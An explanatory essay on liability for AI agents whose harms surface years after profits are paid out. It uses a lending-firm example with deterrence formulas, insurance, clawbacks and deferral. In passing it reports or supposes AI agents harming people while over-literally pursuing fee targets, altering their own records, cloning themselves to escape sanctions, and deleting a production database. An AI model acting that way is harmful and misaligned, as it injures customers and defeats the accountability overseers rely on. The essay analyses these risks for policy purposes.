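# Liability for AI agents when the harm surfaces long after the gains are taken

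## Background: when the gain comes before the harm is found

Liability rules determine who pays when an activity causes a loss. An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own to pursue a goal someone has given it, for example by paying, trading, contracting or changing records. Liability for agents becomes difficult when an agent earns money today and the loss is discovered years later.

Suppose a small lending firm deploys an agent to manage its customers' borrowing, and the agent moves customers into loans that do not suit them. The firm earns $10 million in fees in the first year and pays it all out to its owners. The customers lose $30 million. There is a 50% chance that someone discovers the harm, and if so, they discover it in year five, when the firm has $8 million left.

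Customers who win in court at that point can collect at most $8 million from the firm. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages a court would award, and this firm is judgment-proof for most of what it owes. The owners still have the $10 million, or have spent it. This can happen without anyone planning it, since the owners may have believed the fees were honest income. But the detection lag, the time between the act that causes a loss and its discovery, also weakens the firm's reason to check its agent, because the $10 million gain is certain, while the chance of losing the $8 million is even. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) describes the general worry that a company may forgo further spending on safety if it expects liability claims to cost less than the precautions.

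### The parties

The lending firm is the deployer, the company that puts the agent to work and takes the gains. The developer is the company that builds the underlying AI model. Often a third company turns the general model into a lending product. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) calls this third company the agent provider. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "deployer" and calls a firm like the lender the "user".

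Knowledge is split in the same way. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but do not know how anyone will use them. The firm using the model knows the use but may know nothing about the failure modes. In the lending case, the harm arises because the model pursues numerical targets too literally and its target is fee income. The developer might know the first fact, while the lender knows the second.

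The customers bear the loss first. Third parties, who had no dealings with the agent, may bear some of it later. For example, an investor that bought the loans from the lender loses money when the borrowers default. The firm may also have an insurance policy that covers such claims, or that it believes covers them.

A bank customer who lets a personal AI agent move money fills two of these roles, deployer and customer. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported in October that Bank of America was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that an AI authorises. A month later, *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reported that large American banks were telling customers they would be on their own if an agent made a mistake or someone hacked it.

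### Late discovery and late harm

People often confuse harm that is discovered late with harm that happens late. One customer of the lending firm pays too much interest from the first month but does not notice until year five, so only the discovery is late. Another customer gets a loan with a low opening rate that jumps in year four. In this case the harm itself is late, because the customer loses nothing for three years, then loses a good deal and notices at once.

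Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, deals with injuries that are discovered late. CALI's textbook chapter *Statutes of Limitation and Repose* gives two examples. One person suffers professionally from a defamatory statement and only afterwards learns that it exists. Another is exposed to a defective design whose effects take time to become noticeable. In both cases, courts can apply the discovery rule, which starts the clock for bringing a claim when the claimant discovers the injury.

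The US Supreme Court distinguished two kinds of legal deadline in *CTS v. Waldburger* (2014). A limitation period, the ordinary deadline for a claim, starts when the claimant could first sue. A repose period starts at the defendant's last culpable act, so it can end before anyone has been injured. The company in that case had sold a contaminated factory site in 1987. Landowners on and around the site learned in 2009 that their well water was contaminated, twelve years after North Carolina's ten-year repose period had ended. The Court held that federal law did not override that period.

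The remedies differ too. More checking shortens the delay when a harm is discovered late. An auditor who reads the loan files in year two can find the overpriced loan three years sooner. If the loss has not happened yet, the auditor can at best find the risk of one in the small print about the rate rise, and the borrower may have no damages to claim at that stage. Money set aside early can pay for either kind of harm, but when the harm itself comes late, someone has to decide how much to hold before anyone can measure the loss.

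### The instruments and when each one acts

Under negligence, the usual form of liability, the deployer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it took care. A court may also order disgorgement, which takes the defendant's profit from a wrong (here $10 million) rather than compensating for the loss ($30 million). All of these come after the harm is discovered, but liability can have an effect earlier, because a firm that fears a judgment in year five has a reason to test its agent in year one.

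A clawback takes back money that the firm has already paid out. Under deferral, the firm credits the owners with their share but pays it only after a set number of years, if no harm has appeared, which avoids having to recover it later. Escrow puts the money with a third party, who releases it only on agreed conditions. A bond is money or a guarantee that the firm posts before the agent does anything and forfeits if the agent causes a covered harm. Any scheme that holds money for a fixed time must hold it for longer than the harm takes to be discovered. With a three-year hold, the owners of the lending firm collect in year four, but the harm isn't discovered until year five.

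| Instrument | When it acts | Whose money it reaches in the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | After discovery and a successful claim | The firm's remaining $8 million; the developer's assets too, if a court finds the developer liable |
| Clawback | After discovery | The owners' $10 million, as far as they still have it |
| Deferral | While the firm holds the money | Whatever part of the $10 million the owners have not yet received |
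| Escrow | While a third party holds the money | The fees in the third party's account |
| Bond | Posted before the act, forfeited after discovery | The sum the firm posted, or the guarantor's money |
| Insurance | Bought in advance, pays after a claim | The insurer's, up to the limit of the policy |

The two main forms of liability insurance treat delay in opposite ways. An occurrence policy pays for harm that happened during the policy period, whenever the claim arrives. Progressive's *Claims-made vs. Occurrence*, an insurer's guide for small businesses, gives the example of an electrician whose occurrence policy covered the calendar year 2016. When a customer claims in February 2017 over work from October 2016, the expired policy still pays. A claims-made policy pays only if the claim also arrives during the policy period or an agreed extension. NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, from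 the association of US state insurance regulators, defines a claims-made policy as one that requires both the event and the claim to fall within the term.

For the customer who overpaid from the first month, an occurrence policy from year one covers a claim made in year five. A claims-made policy from year one covers that claim only if the firm kept renewing it or bought an extension. For the customer whose rate jumped in year four, an insurer could well date the loss to year four, and an occurrence policy that lapsed after year one would not cover it.

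Renewed claims-made policies usually carry a retroactive date and cover events from that date onwards. Their prices roughly indicate how long harm stays hidden. In a fact sheet on medical malpractice cover, the American Academy of Actuaries (2017) explains that a first-year claims-made policy is relatively inexpensive, and that the premium then rises each year until it approaches the price of occurrence cover about five to eight years after the retroactive date. This is probably because a first-year policy picks up only the mistakes that both happen and surface within twelve months. Insurers call losses that have happened but not yet surfaced "incurred but not reported", and set aside an estimated sum for them. At the end of year one, the lending firm has $30 million of such customer losses and has set aside nothing for them.

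### What may be different about agents

A human sales team on commission could produce the same figures. Herbosch argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, and that negligence and product liability law can handle them with targeted adjustments. Reed and colleagues are less comfortable with familiar analogies. They think an agent is harder to predict than an employee because it chooses its own means to the goal and does not reach decisions as a person does. If Herbosch is right, the remedies for older slow harms should mostly carry over. Four features of agents give reason to check whether they do, though none of these features yet establishes that agents are worse.

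Agents take many small actions quickly. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warns that where AI makes "thousands of micro-decisions over time", customers may be harmed before they know it. If the lending agent's $30 million is spread over 20,000 customers, the average loss is $1,500, and few people hire a lawyer to investigate a loss of that size. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual controls on anyone who acts for another, will work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at such speed and scale. But automation can also shorten the lag. Mills expects firms that use AI well to detect harm earlier, and software that reads every loan file could find a pattern that a yearly sample would miss.

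Fifty copies of a lending agent can share one flaw, whereas fifty loan officers each have their own bad habits. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model to estimate the capital needed to cover an agent's recoverable financial losses at a 99% confidence level. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256 agents that fail independently, each needs only $153, because bad luck in one place averages out against good luck elsewhere. If the 256 share a base model, each needs $782, about five times as much. Buying from several developers may not restore the averaging. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weaker models from the same company. Real markets may behave differently.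 A shared flaw can be found sooner, because one customer's complaint can expose every similar loan, but all the claims then arrive together at a firm with $8 million.

The party facing the claim often holds the evidence. This is partly an old problem, since lenders have always kept the loan files. But when an agent chose the loan, the customer also needs evidence of why it chose that one, and Reed and colleagues note that an AI model's explanation of its own reasoning has no necessary connection with the truth. A lender that deletes its logs after two years will have none to produce for a claim in year five. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) adds that a misbehaving agent may try to alter its own records. It also notes that victims today depend on human processes and sometimes on goodwill, as when the head of the software company Replit promised a refund after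 an agent deleted a production database.

Companies that operate AI agents may be cheap to set up and wind down. A lender whose agent does the work needs few staff and little office space, and its owners lose little by closing it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how an agent under sanction could also start afresh, by cloning itself and acquiring new credentials. It likens this to a "phoenix company", a business whose owners escape its debts by letting it fail and then begin again under another name. The paper suggests attaching a fund or insurance policy to the agent, on the model of the Roman *peculium*, property that a slave managed and whose value capped the owner's liability. Such a cap would disadvantage victims whose losses exceed the fund.

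Another answer is to pursue individuals, who cannot dissolve themselves as companies can. According to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), the FCA intends to use its existing senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing that involves agents. Mills suggests that personal accountability could also stop firms from treating penalties as a price worth paying. The same review predicts that the regime will come under strain at the highest level of autonomy, where a manager only monitors the agent and meaningful human control is hard to show.

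### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models predict what a profit-seeking firm would do, given the lag, its assets and the chance of discovery. They can be used to rank the instruments, but only for firms that behave as the models assume. The record of securities and pay clawbacks is evidence of real behaviour, including how often anyone recovers the money, but it covers human executives. Pollution and asbestos cases provide examples of lags lasting decades, and of many companies that had or had not kept enough to pay. But those harms were physical and left traces in soil and lungs that defendants could not delete.

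Tests of AI agents show what agents do under conditions that researchers chose. Known incidents show what agents have done in ordinary use, but they underrepresent the losses that stay hidden longest. Prototype escrow systems can show that software is able to hold and release money by rule, but not whether deployers would accept such a system. Insurers' policy wordings and prices are some evidence of risk because insurers lose money when they misjudge it, although with so little claims history they may be guessing too. Statutes and court decisions determine what a late claimant may ask for, which can be much more than the claimant ever collects.

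## What liability theory predicts when harm is found late

To model how carefully the lending firm will check its agent, economists compare the gain from a harmful act with what the firm expects to pay for it. They assume the firm cares only about money and knows the odds. Few firms fit that description exactly, but the comparison helps separate the problems a court can correct from those it can't.

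### The deterrence condition

If the firm is certain to pay at once for all the harm its agent causes, it would lose $30 million to gain $10 million, so it has a strong reason to stop the agent. If the probability p that anyone discovers the harm H is only 50%, the firm's expected payment falls to p × H, or $15 million, which is still more than the gain.

Delay lowers the bill again, because the firm can invest the money in the meantime. At an annual discount rate r, a dollar due in T years is worth e^(−rT) dollars today, where e is about 2.718. At 10%, a dollar due in five years is worth about 61 cents, and the expected bill drops to $9.1 million. Lastly, the firm cannot pay more than the assets A that it holds when the claim arrives, so it pays the smaller of H and A, written min(H, A). The full expression is:

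expected present cost = p × e^(−rT) × min(H, A)

Liability deters the harmful act if the expected cost is at least as large as the gain. With $8 million left, the lending firm faces an expected cost of $2.4 million and comes out $7.6 million ahead. Even a firm that could pay in full would come out $0.9 million ahead, but that firm would lose money if the lag were shorter than about four years.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that economists had used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof" as synonyms, and propose distinguishing them. A defendant whom nobody finds lowers p, while a defendant who cannot pay lowers A, and the two problems need different remedies. A long lag can worsen both, since records disappear and owners withdraw money. If the agent is still running, H grows as well. The discount rate therefore captures only part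 of the effect of delay.

### Interest and the damages multiplier

A court could try to restore the full $30 million by raising the award. Interest from the date of the loss offsets the delay, raising $30 million to H × e^(rT), or $49.5 million, by year five. A multiplier offsets the harms that go undiscovered. If victims discover only half of such harms, the firm has to pay double for each one discovered, which is H / p, or $60 million. Applying both gives H × e^(rT) / p, or about $99 million.

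| Award in year five | Expected present cost if the firm can pay it | Expected present cost with $8 million left |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million (the harm alone) | $9.1 million | $2.4 million |
| $49.5 million (with interest) | $15 million | $2.4 million |
| $60 million (with the multiplier) | $18.2 million | $2.4 million |
| $98.9 million (with both) | $30 million | $2.4 million |

An award of $33 million would be enough to wipe out the profit in this case. Raising it to $99 million would also make the firm count every dollar of harm when it decides how much checking to buy, and would deter a firm that stood to gain $20 million.

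Interest is much easier to justify than the multiplier. It pays customers for the years they went without their money, and a court needs only the dates and a rate to calculate it. If the court's rate is lower than the firm's own discount rate, the firm still gains something from the delay. At a court rate of 5%, the award would be $38.5 million, which has a present value of $11.7 million to the firm instead of $15 million. The multiplier requires an estimate of how many similar harms nobody ever found, and it gives the customers who sue more than they lost. Punitive damages, which courts add for outrageous or reckless conduct, can have some of the same effect, but courts do not usually set them by dividing the harm by p.

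The firm owes no interest for the time before customers lost anything, because they still had the use of their money. Suppose the whole $30 million loss fell in year four, when low opening rates jumped, and there was again an even chance that someone would notice, this time immediately. A $60 million award in year four would have an expected present cost of $20.1 million, which equals the present value of the loss, so adding four years of interest would overcharge the firm. If the customers noticed only in year six, the firm would owe two years of interest. This assumes that the firm and its customers discount the future at the same rate, but an impatient firm may discount it much more steeply.

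The last column of the table does not change because a firm with $8 million pays at most $8 million, whatever the court awards. Better detection can't close the gap either. Even if someone were certain to discover the harm on the first day, the firm would lose only $8 million and keep $10 million.

### When the firm cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis of this case. In its example, an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. The injurer chooses a level of care, which has a cost and lowers the probability of an accident. The socially best level minimises the cost of care plus the expected loss. An injurer who is strictly liable but has too few assets to cover the loss minimises the cost of care plus the expected payment, which is smaller. He therefore takes too little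 care, and if his assets are low enough he takes none.

Such an injurer also has little reason to insure. If he buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium goes toward the $70,000 he would never have had to pay. In the model, an injurer who is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and one who dislikes risk buys it only if his assets exceed a critical level.

The injurer also decides whether to engage in the activity and how much of it to do. Economists call this the activity level, as distinct from the care level. For a driver, the activity level is the number of miles he drives and the care level is how cautiously he drives them. A judgment-proof firm gets both wrong, so the lending firm will check its agent too little and let it handle too many customers.

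Regulators could refuse entry to anyone whose assets fall below a set minimum. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studies this rule with the same capped payment, x + p(x) × min(y, h), where y is assets and h is harm. He finds that the best minimum is always below the full harm. People with assets just short of the harm behave almost as well as they should, so admitting them does almost no damage, and some of them would produce benefits greater than the harm they risk. His 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars in losses but has expected losses of only about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would shut out owners who would willingly pay the $100,000.

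Compulsory insurance lets those owners take part but charges them for the risk. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected liability of $1,000 without insurance, but pays a premium of $5,000 for $500,000 of cover. If the insurer can see how careful he is, a precaution that lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premium, compared with $100 in expected liability if he were uninsured. If the insurer cannot see this, insurance weakens his incentive to take care, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium leaves him with less to lose. Shavell concludes that a plain asset requirement may then be better. Trout (2025), who works for an AI underwriting company, similarly argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only where insurers' monitoring and pricing outweigh the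 carelessness that cover encourages.

In these models, the act, the accident and the payment all happen at the same time, so the injurer's assets never change. In the lending case, a regulator could check on the day of deployment that the firm held $30 million, but the owners could still withdraw it in year two. Insurance replaces the firm's $8 million with the insurer's much larger assets, but the insurer also gains from low detection rates and long delays. A fair premium for the full $30 million would be $9.1 million, the same figure as for a firm that can pay, and the $10 million in fees would still cover it.

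### Firms that shed assets on purpose

*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) studies firms that have few assets by choice rather than by bad luck. It opens with New York taxis in the 1990s, when accidents rose by 41%. A taxi business's main asset was its medallion, a licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, which gave the bank a claim ahead of any injured pedestrian's. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

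In their worked example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion and then earns $200 from it. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that causes $1,000 of harm. If the loan is secured, the bank takes the medallion after an accident and the victim gets the remaining $200. If the victim ranked ahead of the bank, the victim would get $500. The secured loan therefore shifts $30 on average from the victim to the entrepreneur.

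In the example, putting victims first leads the entrepreneur to take less care. Suppose that an effort costing $18 lowers the chance of an accident from 20% to 10%. With a secured loan, he pays no interest (the example sets the risk-free rate at zero) and stands to lose $200, so the effort saves him $20 on average and he makes it. A bank that ranks behind the victim charges about 11% to cover its risk. That reduces his stake to $167, so the effort saves him only $16.70 and he skips it. Borrowing too much also removes his reason to take care, because if he borrows against the $200 of earnings as well and spends the money, he has nothing left to lose. Che and Spier therefore propose letting secured lenders rank first only up to a limit, here $300, and placing any further borrowing behind the victims.

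A lender run by an AI agent could easily do the same, since its assets are mostly loans and future fees. If the owners borrowed against the remaining $8 million and paid that out too, the expected cost in the formula would fall to zero. Che and Spier describe the evidence on how often companies do this as mixed. For individuals, they cite a 2003 survey in which 35% of people with more than $1 million had an asset protection plan, up from 17% three years earlier.

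### Negligence or strict liability

The choice of liability rule matters more when a firm is short of money. Suppose the lending firm can spend $2 million in year one on checks that halve the chance that the agent harms customers and leave the fees unchanged. The checks save $15 million in expected harm, so the firm ought to buy them. Under strict liability, they reduce the firm's expected cost from $2.4 million to $1.2 million, a saving too small to justify their price. Under negligence, if a court regards the checks as reasonable care, a firm that buys them owes nothing even if harm follows. The firm then saves the whole $2.4 million, so it buys the checks.

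Shavell proved that, in general, an injurer needs fewer assets to have reason to take proper care under negligence than under strict liability. With the lender's numbers, the firm takes proper care once it has $6.6 million under negligence and $13.2 million under strict liability. Late and missed discovery raise both thresholds, which would be $2 million and $4 million if discovery were certain and immediate.

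*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) applies the argument to an AI developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion of harm. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. An advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer would stop at the basic programme, because the advanced one costs another $40 million and saves only $25 million in expected payments. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a reason to spend more on safety.

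That is right for the advanced programme if courts accept it as reasonable care. The developer then spends $50 million and avoids liability, whereas the basic programme would cost it $60 million including expected liability payments. But if courts require the comprehensive programme, a developer that considers only money will choose the basic one and risk being found negligent, because the basic programme costs it $60 million and the comprehensive one $200 million. A standard set too high for the firm's assets can thus produce less care than a lower one. Ramakrishnan allows that the incentive depends on how closely courts track reductions in risk. By the same arithmetic, the advanced programme becomes the cheaper choice once it gives the developer a better than 60% chance of escaping liability.

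There is also a technical dispute about how to model care. Shavell treats it as effort, which leaves the injurer's assets intact, and finds that negligence induces more care than strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money. One factor is that a firm close to insolvency buys safety partly with money that victims could otherwise have claimed. Testing an AI agent does cost money, but in the lending example negligence still induces more care even if the $2 million comes out of the firm's $8 million.

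Late discovery weakens the case for a negligence rule in a way these models leave out. The claimant has to prove what the firm did or failed to do five years earlier, perhaps after the firm has deleted its logs. If this difficulty halves the chance of a successful claim, the expected cost of carelessness under negligence falls to $1.2 million and the firm no longer buys the checks. Courts can presume negligence unless the firm proves that it took care. Ramakrishnan favours a version of this presumption for AI models that malfunction in clearly unacceptable ways. The presumption would also give firms a reason to keep their records.

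For activity levels, though, strict liability usually ranks above negligence. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing for the harm its care doesn't prevent, so it has no reason to limit how many customers its agent serves. A solvent firm under strict liability pays for that harm and would consider it when deciding how many customers to serve. This advantage also depends on assets, because a firm with $8 million to lose can lose no more whether its agent serves 20,000 customers or 200,000. Ramakrishnan doubts that negligence is so limited, since courts can hold that a firm was careless to release a dangerous product at all. Customers do better under strict liability if there is money to collect, because under negligence they bear the losses that a careful firm causes.

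### How often and how fast fraud comes to light

The 50% chance and the five-year lag in the example are invented. Nobody has measured either figure for AI agents, but there is evidence on fraud by people.

The best estimate of p comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and short-sellers looked for further scandals among them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared 353 large former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the Andersen clients, then the normal chance of detection is the exposure rate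 at the other companies divided by the rate at the Andersen clients. This ratio was about one-third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%.

The first assumption looks reasonable. On eight measures from 1998 to 2000, Andersen's clients were no more prone to misconduct than other auditors' clients, and the difference in exposure disappeared in 2004–2006. The second is doubtful, but if it is wrong, the true detection rate is even lower. The estimate also depends on the type of misconduct. It is 29% for securities fraud that auditors detected, based on only 21 cases, and 52% for cases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission took action. For securities fraud, the estimate is 29% among companies with less than $750 million in assets and 47% among larger ones. The lending firm is much smaller than most of these companies, and its customers have no analysts or short-sellers working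 for them. On the other hand, these were alleged frauds against investors, and people may hide fraud better than a badly aimed agent hides an unsuitable loan.

The largest source for T is a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. The median fraud ran for 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. The median duration was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for those by owners and executives. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $1.1 million for those that lasted more than five years.

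These figures probably understate the lag for harm to customers. Examiners each described the largest case they had investigated in a period of about 20 months, and the survey included only completed investigations with a likely culprit. It therefore omits undiscovered frauds, which include the longest. The victims were also employers, who can audit their own books. However, the duration runs from the start of the scheme, so the lag for later losses was shorter than the reported duration.

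With a one-third chance of detection and a one-year lag, the formula gives an expected cost of $9.0 million for a lending firm that can pay in full and $2.4 million for one with $8 million. These results are close to those in the invented example, but here the main cause is missed detection, which removes two-thirds of the deterrent, while the one-year delay removes only about 10%. For harms like these, interest would restore little of the deterrent and the multiplier would restore a good deal, though the confidence interval allows a multiplier anywhere from 2.2 to 4.1. The estimates are rough because they combine two sources that cover different frauds.

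Even after the frauds in ACFE's cases were discovered, 56% of the victims recovered nothing. Only 25% filed a civil suit, although 82% of those suits ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, but a lender run by an agent would have few employees to send them. Automated monitoring might make up for the missing tips, since the frauds it caught had a median duration of seven months, but it was the first to detect only a few percent of the cases.

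### The incentive not to look

Automated monitoring works only if someone wants to know what it finds, and liability can give a firm reasons not to. According to Ramakrishnan, an AI developer that tests for risks can cite the tests as evidence of reasonable care, but the same results help a claimant prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk. Makers of toxic products have long faced the same choice about whether to test.

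The formula shows how strong this incentive can be. If a solvent lending firm finds the harm in the first months, tells its customers and pays them, it spends $30 million. If it says nothing, its expected cost is $9.1 million. The firm then gains nothing by looking for harm unless it can fix the problem quietly, and it loses by looking if the search leaves records that raise p.

Strict liability removes one reason for a firm to stay ignorant, because the claimant no longer needs to prove what the firm knew or did. Ramakrishnan considers this at best a partial solution. Evidence that the firm caused the harm still hurts its case, and evidence that it knew can still increase the award. A developer might prefer to release a model in a form that keeps no record of its use, because victims would struggle to show that the model was involved. Under negligence, a court can at least hold that choice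 against the developer.

A more direct reply is to charge less to firms that report themselves. The multiplier exists to make up for harms that nobody finds, and that reason does not apply when a firm reports the harm itself. Suppose courts would award $99 million in year five against a firm that stayed silent. Silence would then have an expected present cost of $30 million, the same as reporting early and paying customers in full. A small discount for reporting would make it less expensive than silence, and customers would still recover nearly everything. Without the multiplier, the firm would report only if reporting cost it less than $9.1 million, so customers would have to forgo compensation for more than two-thirds of their losses.

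A discount for reporting also has to encourage firms to look for harm, since they cannot report what they have not found. It does this best when a firm can still limit the damage, for example by stopping the agent after three months instead of five years. The multiplier does not deter a lender with only $8 million, so that lender would report the harm only if doing so cost it less than $2.4 million. Its customers would then recover at most 8 cents for each dollar they had lost.

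## What theory says about holding money back or taking it back

If someone had held back the lending firm's $10 million in fees, its customers could have collected up to $18 million in year five instead of $8 million. The hard part is deciding how long to hold the money. Economists have studied this problem mostly for managers' bonuses.

### When to pay a bonus

*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) analyses work whose consequences appear only over time. A firm wants a manager to take care but cannot see whether she does. Waiting to pay her bonus gives the firm more evidence of what she did. But she discounts future money more steeply than the firm does, so each year of delay makes the bonus more expensive to provide.

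Suppose the lending firm hires a manager to check its agent, and checking it properly costs her $100,000 in effort. If she checks, the agent does no harm. If she doesn't, it does harm that comes to light at a constant rate, with a median lag of five years. She receives her bonus only if no harm has come to light by the payout date.

After one year, there is only a 13% chance that carelessness has cost her the bonus. For that risk to outweigh $100,000 of effort, the bonus must be worth $773,000 to her today. After seven years, the chance is 62%, and a bonus worth $161,000 is enough. The last column assumes her annual discount rate is 8 percentage points higher than the firm's.

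| Payout after | Chance that carelessness has come to light | Value the bonus must have for her today | Cost to the firm today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% | $773,000 | $837,000 |
| 3 years | 34% | $294,000 | $374,000 |
| 7 years | 62% | $161,000 | $282,000 |
| 15 years | 88% | $114,000 | $379,000 |

The rule in *Only Time Will Tell* is to pick the date t that maximises e^(−Δr × t) × I(t). Here Δr is the gap between the two discount rates. I(t) measures how much the firm can have learned by then, which in this example is the second column of the table. The firm keeps waiting while I(t) grows by a larger percentage each year than Δr, and pays when the two are equal. If carelessness comes to light at a constant rate λ, the best date is:

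T = ln(1 + λ/Δr) / λ

With a five-year median lag, λ is about 0.139 and the best date is 7.3 years. With a one-year median, λ is 0.693 and the best date is 3.3 years. A lag five times as long therefore makes the best wait only about 2.2 times as long. By the best date, the firm would have caught 63% of careless managers with the five-year median and 90% with the one-year median.

A bonus, however large, gives the manager no reason to check if it is paid before any harm can appear. For example, if customers' low opening rates jump in year four, a bonus paid in year three is too early.

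The best date to pay the bonus also depends on what the manager could earn elsewhere. Suppose other employers' offers force the firm to give her a package worth $250,000. With a bonus of that size, a 40% chance of losing it is enough, so the firm can pay it after 3.7 years. If she also dislikes risk, the firm should spread her pay over several dates and demand better results for the later payments.

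### When a regulator sets a minimum wait

After the 2008 financial crisis, many regulators made banks defer bonuses. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) model the effect of such rules in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*. In their model, a bank manager chooses once, at the start, how much effort to put into managing risk. More effort lowers the bank's failure rate at every later date. The bank earns a steady income until it fails, so good and bad risk management look the same until then. Shareholders expect taxpayers to rescue the bank's lenders, and the prospect of a rescue lets the bank borrow cheaply. Shareholders therefore want the manager to put less effort into managing risk than would be best for society.

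Shareholders also write the manager's contract. A regulator can delay the payout, but shareholders decide how much care to pay for, and they can change the bonus or the salary in response. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the rule as a tax on every contract that would otherwise pay earlier. Care rises only if the tax makes low care more expensive relative to high care.

Moderate deferral of bonuses can raise care. For example, suppose shareholders can pay for basic care with a bonus after two years, or for thorough care with a bonus after three. Without a required minimum delay, they choose basic care because it leaves them $20,000 better off. A three-year minimum adds $30,000 to the cost of the basic contract and nothing to the cost of the thorough one, so they choose thorough care instead.

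A ten-year minimum would raise the cost of both contracts, but the thorough one by more, because thorough care needs a larger bonus and a larger bonus costs more to defer. If the rule adds $150,000 to the thorough contract and $100,000 to the basic one, shareholders go back to basic care. They may give up on care altogether, since a manager who isn't expected to take any needs no bonus. In the model, care falls towards zero as the minimum wait gets longer. Likewise, if careful checking is worth $350,000 to the lending firm, the firm will pay for it with a seven-year wait but not with a fifteen-year one.

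A rule requiring moderate deferral of pay works reliably only for managers with good outside options. The outside option fixes the total value of such a manager's pay, so shareholders who want more care have to wait for more evidence before paying her. If a manager's outside options are poor, shareholders can also offer a bigger bonus, and the rule's effect then depends on how information arrives. If the bank's failure rate is constant over time, requiring a slightly longer wait leaves her level of care unchanged, and requiring a much longer one reduces it.

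Regulators have also required clawbacks. The model covers only the malus, which cancels a bonus before the manager receives it. It leaves out the recovery of money already paid, which is harder to enforce and which an impatient manager in the model has already spent. Requiring a malus on bonuses changes nothing, because shareholders already make deferred bonuses depend on the bank's survival. But when the required wait is long, they make up a well-placed manager's pay with salary, which the rule does not cover. If the clawback also applies to salary, shareholders cannot hire her on terms that lead her to take little care.

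Capital rules make shareholders fund more of the bank themselves, so they lose more if it fails and have more reason to want care. In the model, deferral alone can produce the best attainable level of care only if the capital requirement is high enough and the manager has a good outside option. The weaker the capital rules, the longer the deferral needs to be, and eventually salary needs to be subject to clawbacks too. In a summary of the paper for a Harvard Law School forum, Hoffmann and colleagues recommend using pay rules only where something restricts the use of capital rules. They note in the paper that limits on dividends would work much like capital rules. For the lending firm, such a limit would keep the $10 million in the business, where it could still earn a return but could also be lost.

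The economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden discussed a draft of the paper at the London School of Economics. In his slides, *The economics of deferral and clawback requirements* (2019), he praises the work but questions whether regulators could use it. The best payout date depends on how impatient the manager is, which she probably knows and the regulator doesn't. In the lending example with a five-year median lag, the best date falls from 10.8 years to 3.8 years as Δr rises from 4 percentage points to 20.

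Von Thadden also objects that the model leaves out the manager's choice of how much risk to take, which is regulators' main concern, and asks whether its caveats amount to telling regulators to stay away from incentive pay. The published version replies that the same two forces, the timing and the size of pay, would still operate if the manager also chose the level of risk, though it only sketches that case. It accepts that a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives would backfire for some of them. A single holding period for every firm that runs AI agents would have the same problem, since trading losses may surface in days and the harm from unsuitable loans in years.

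### How much a holding period catches

If the chance of discovery is constant over time and the median lag is m years, holding the money for t years covers a share 1 − 2^(−t/m) of the harms that eventually surface. Each additional m years halves the share that the hold misses. The cost column below assumes that the lending firm could earn 10% a year on its $10 million and that the escrow account pays 2%, so locking the money up costs 8% a year in simple interest.

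| Holding period | Caught if the median lag is 1 year | Caught if the median lag is 5 years | Cost of locking up $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.5% | 1.1% | $66,000 |
| 1 year | 50% | 13% | $0.8 million |
| 3 years | 87.5% | 34% | $2.4 million |
| 7 years | 99% | 62% | $5.6 million |

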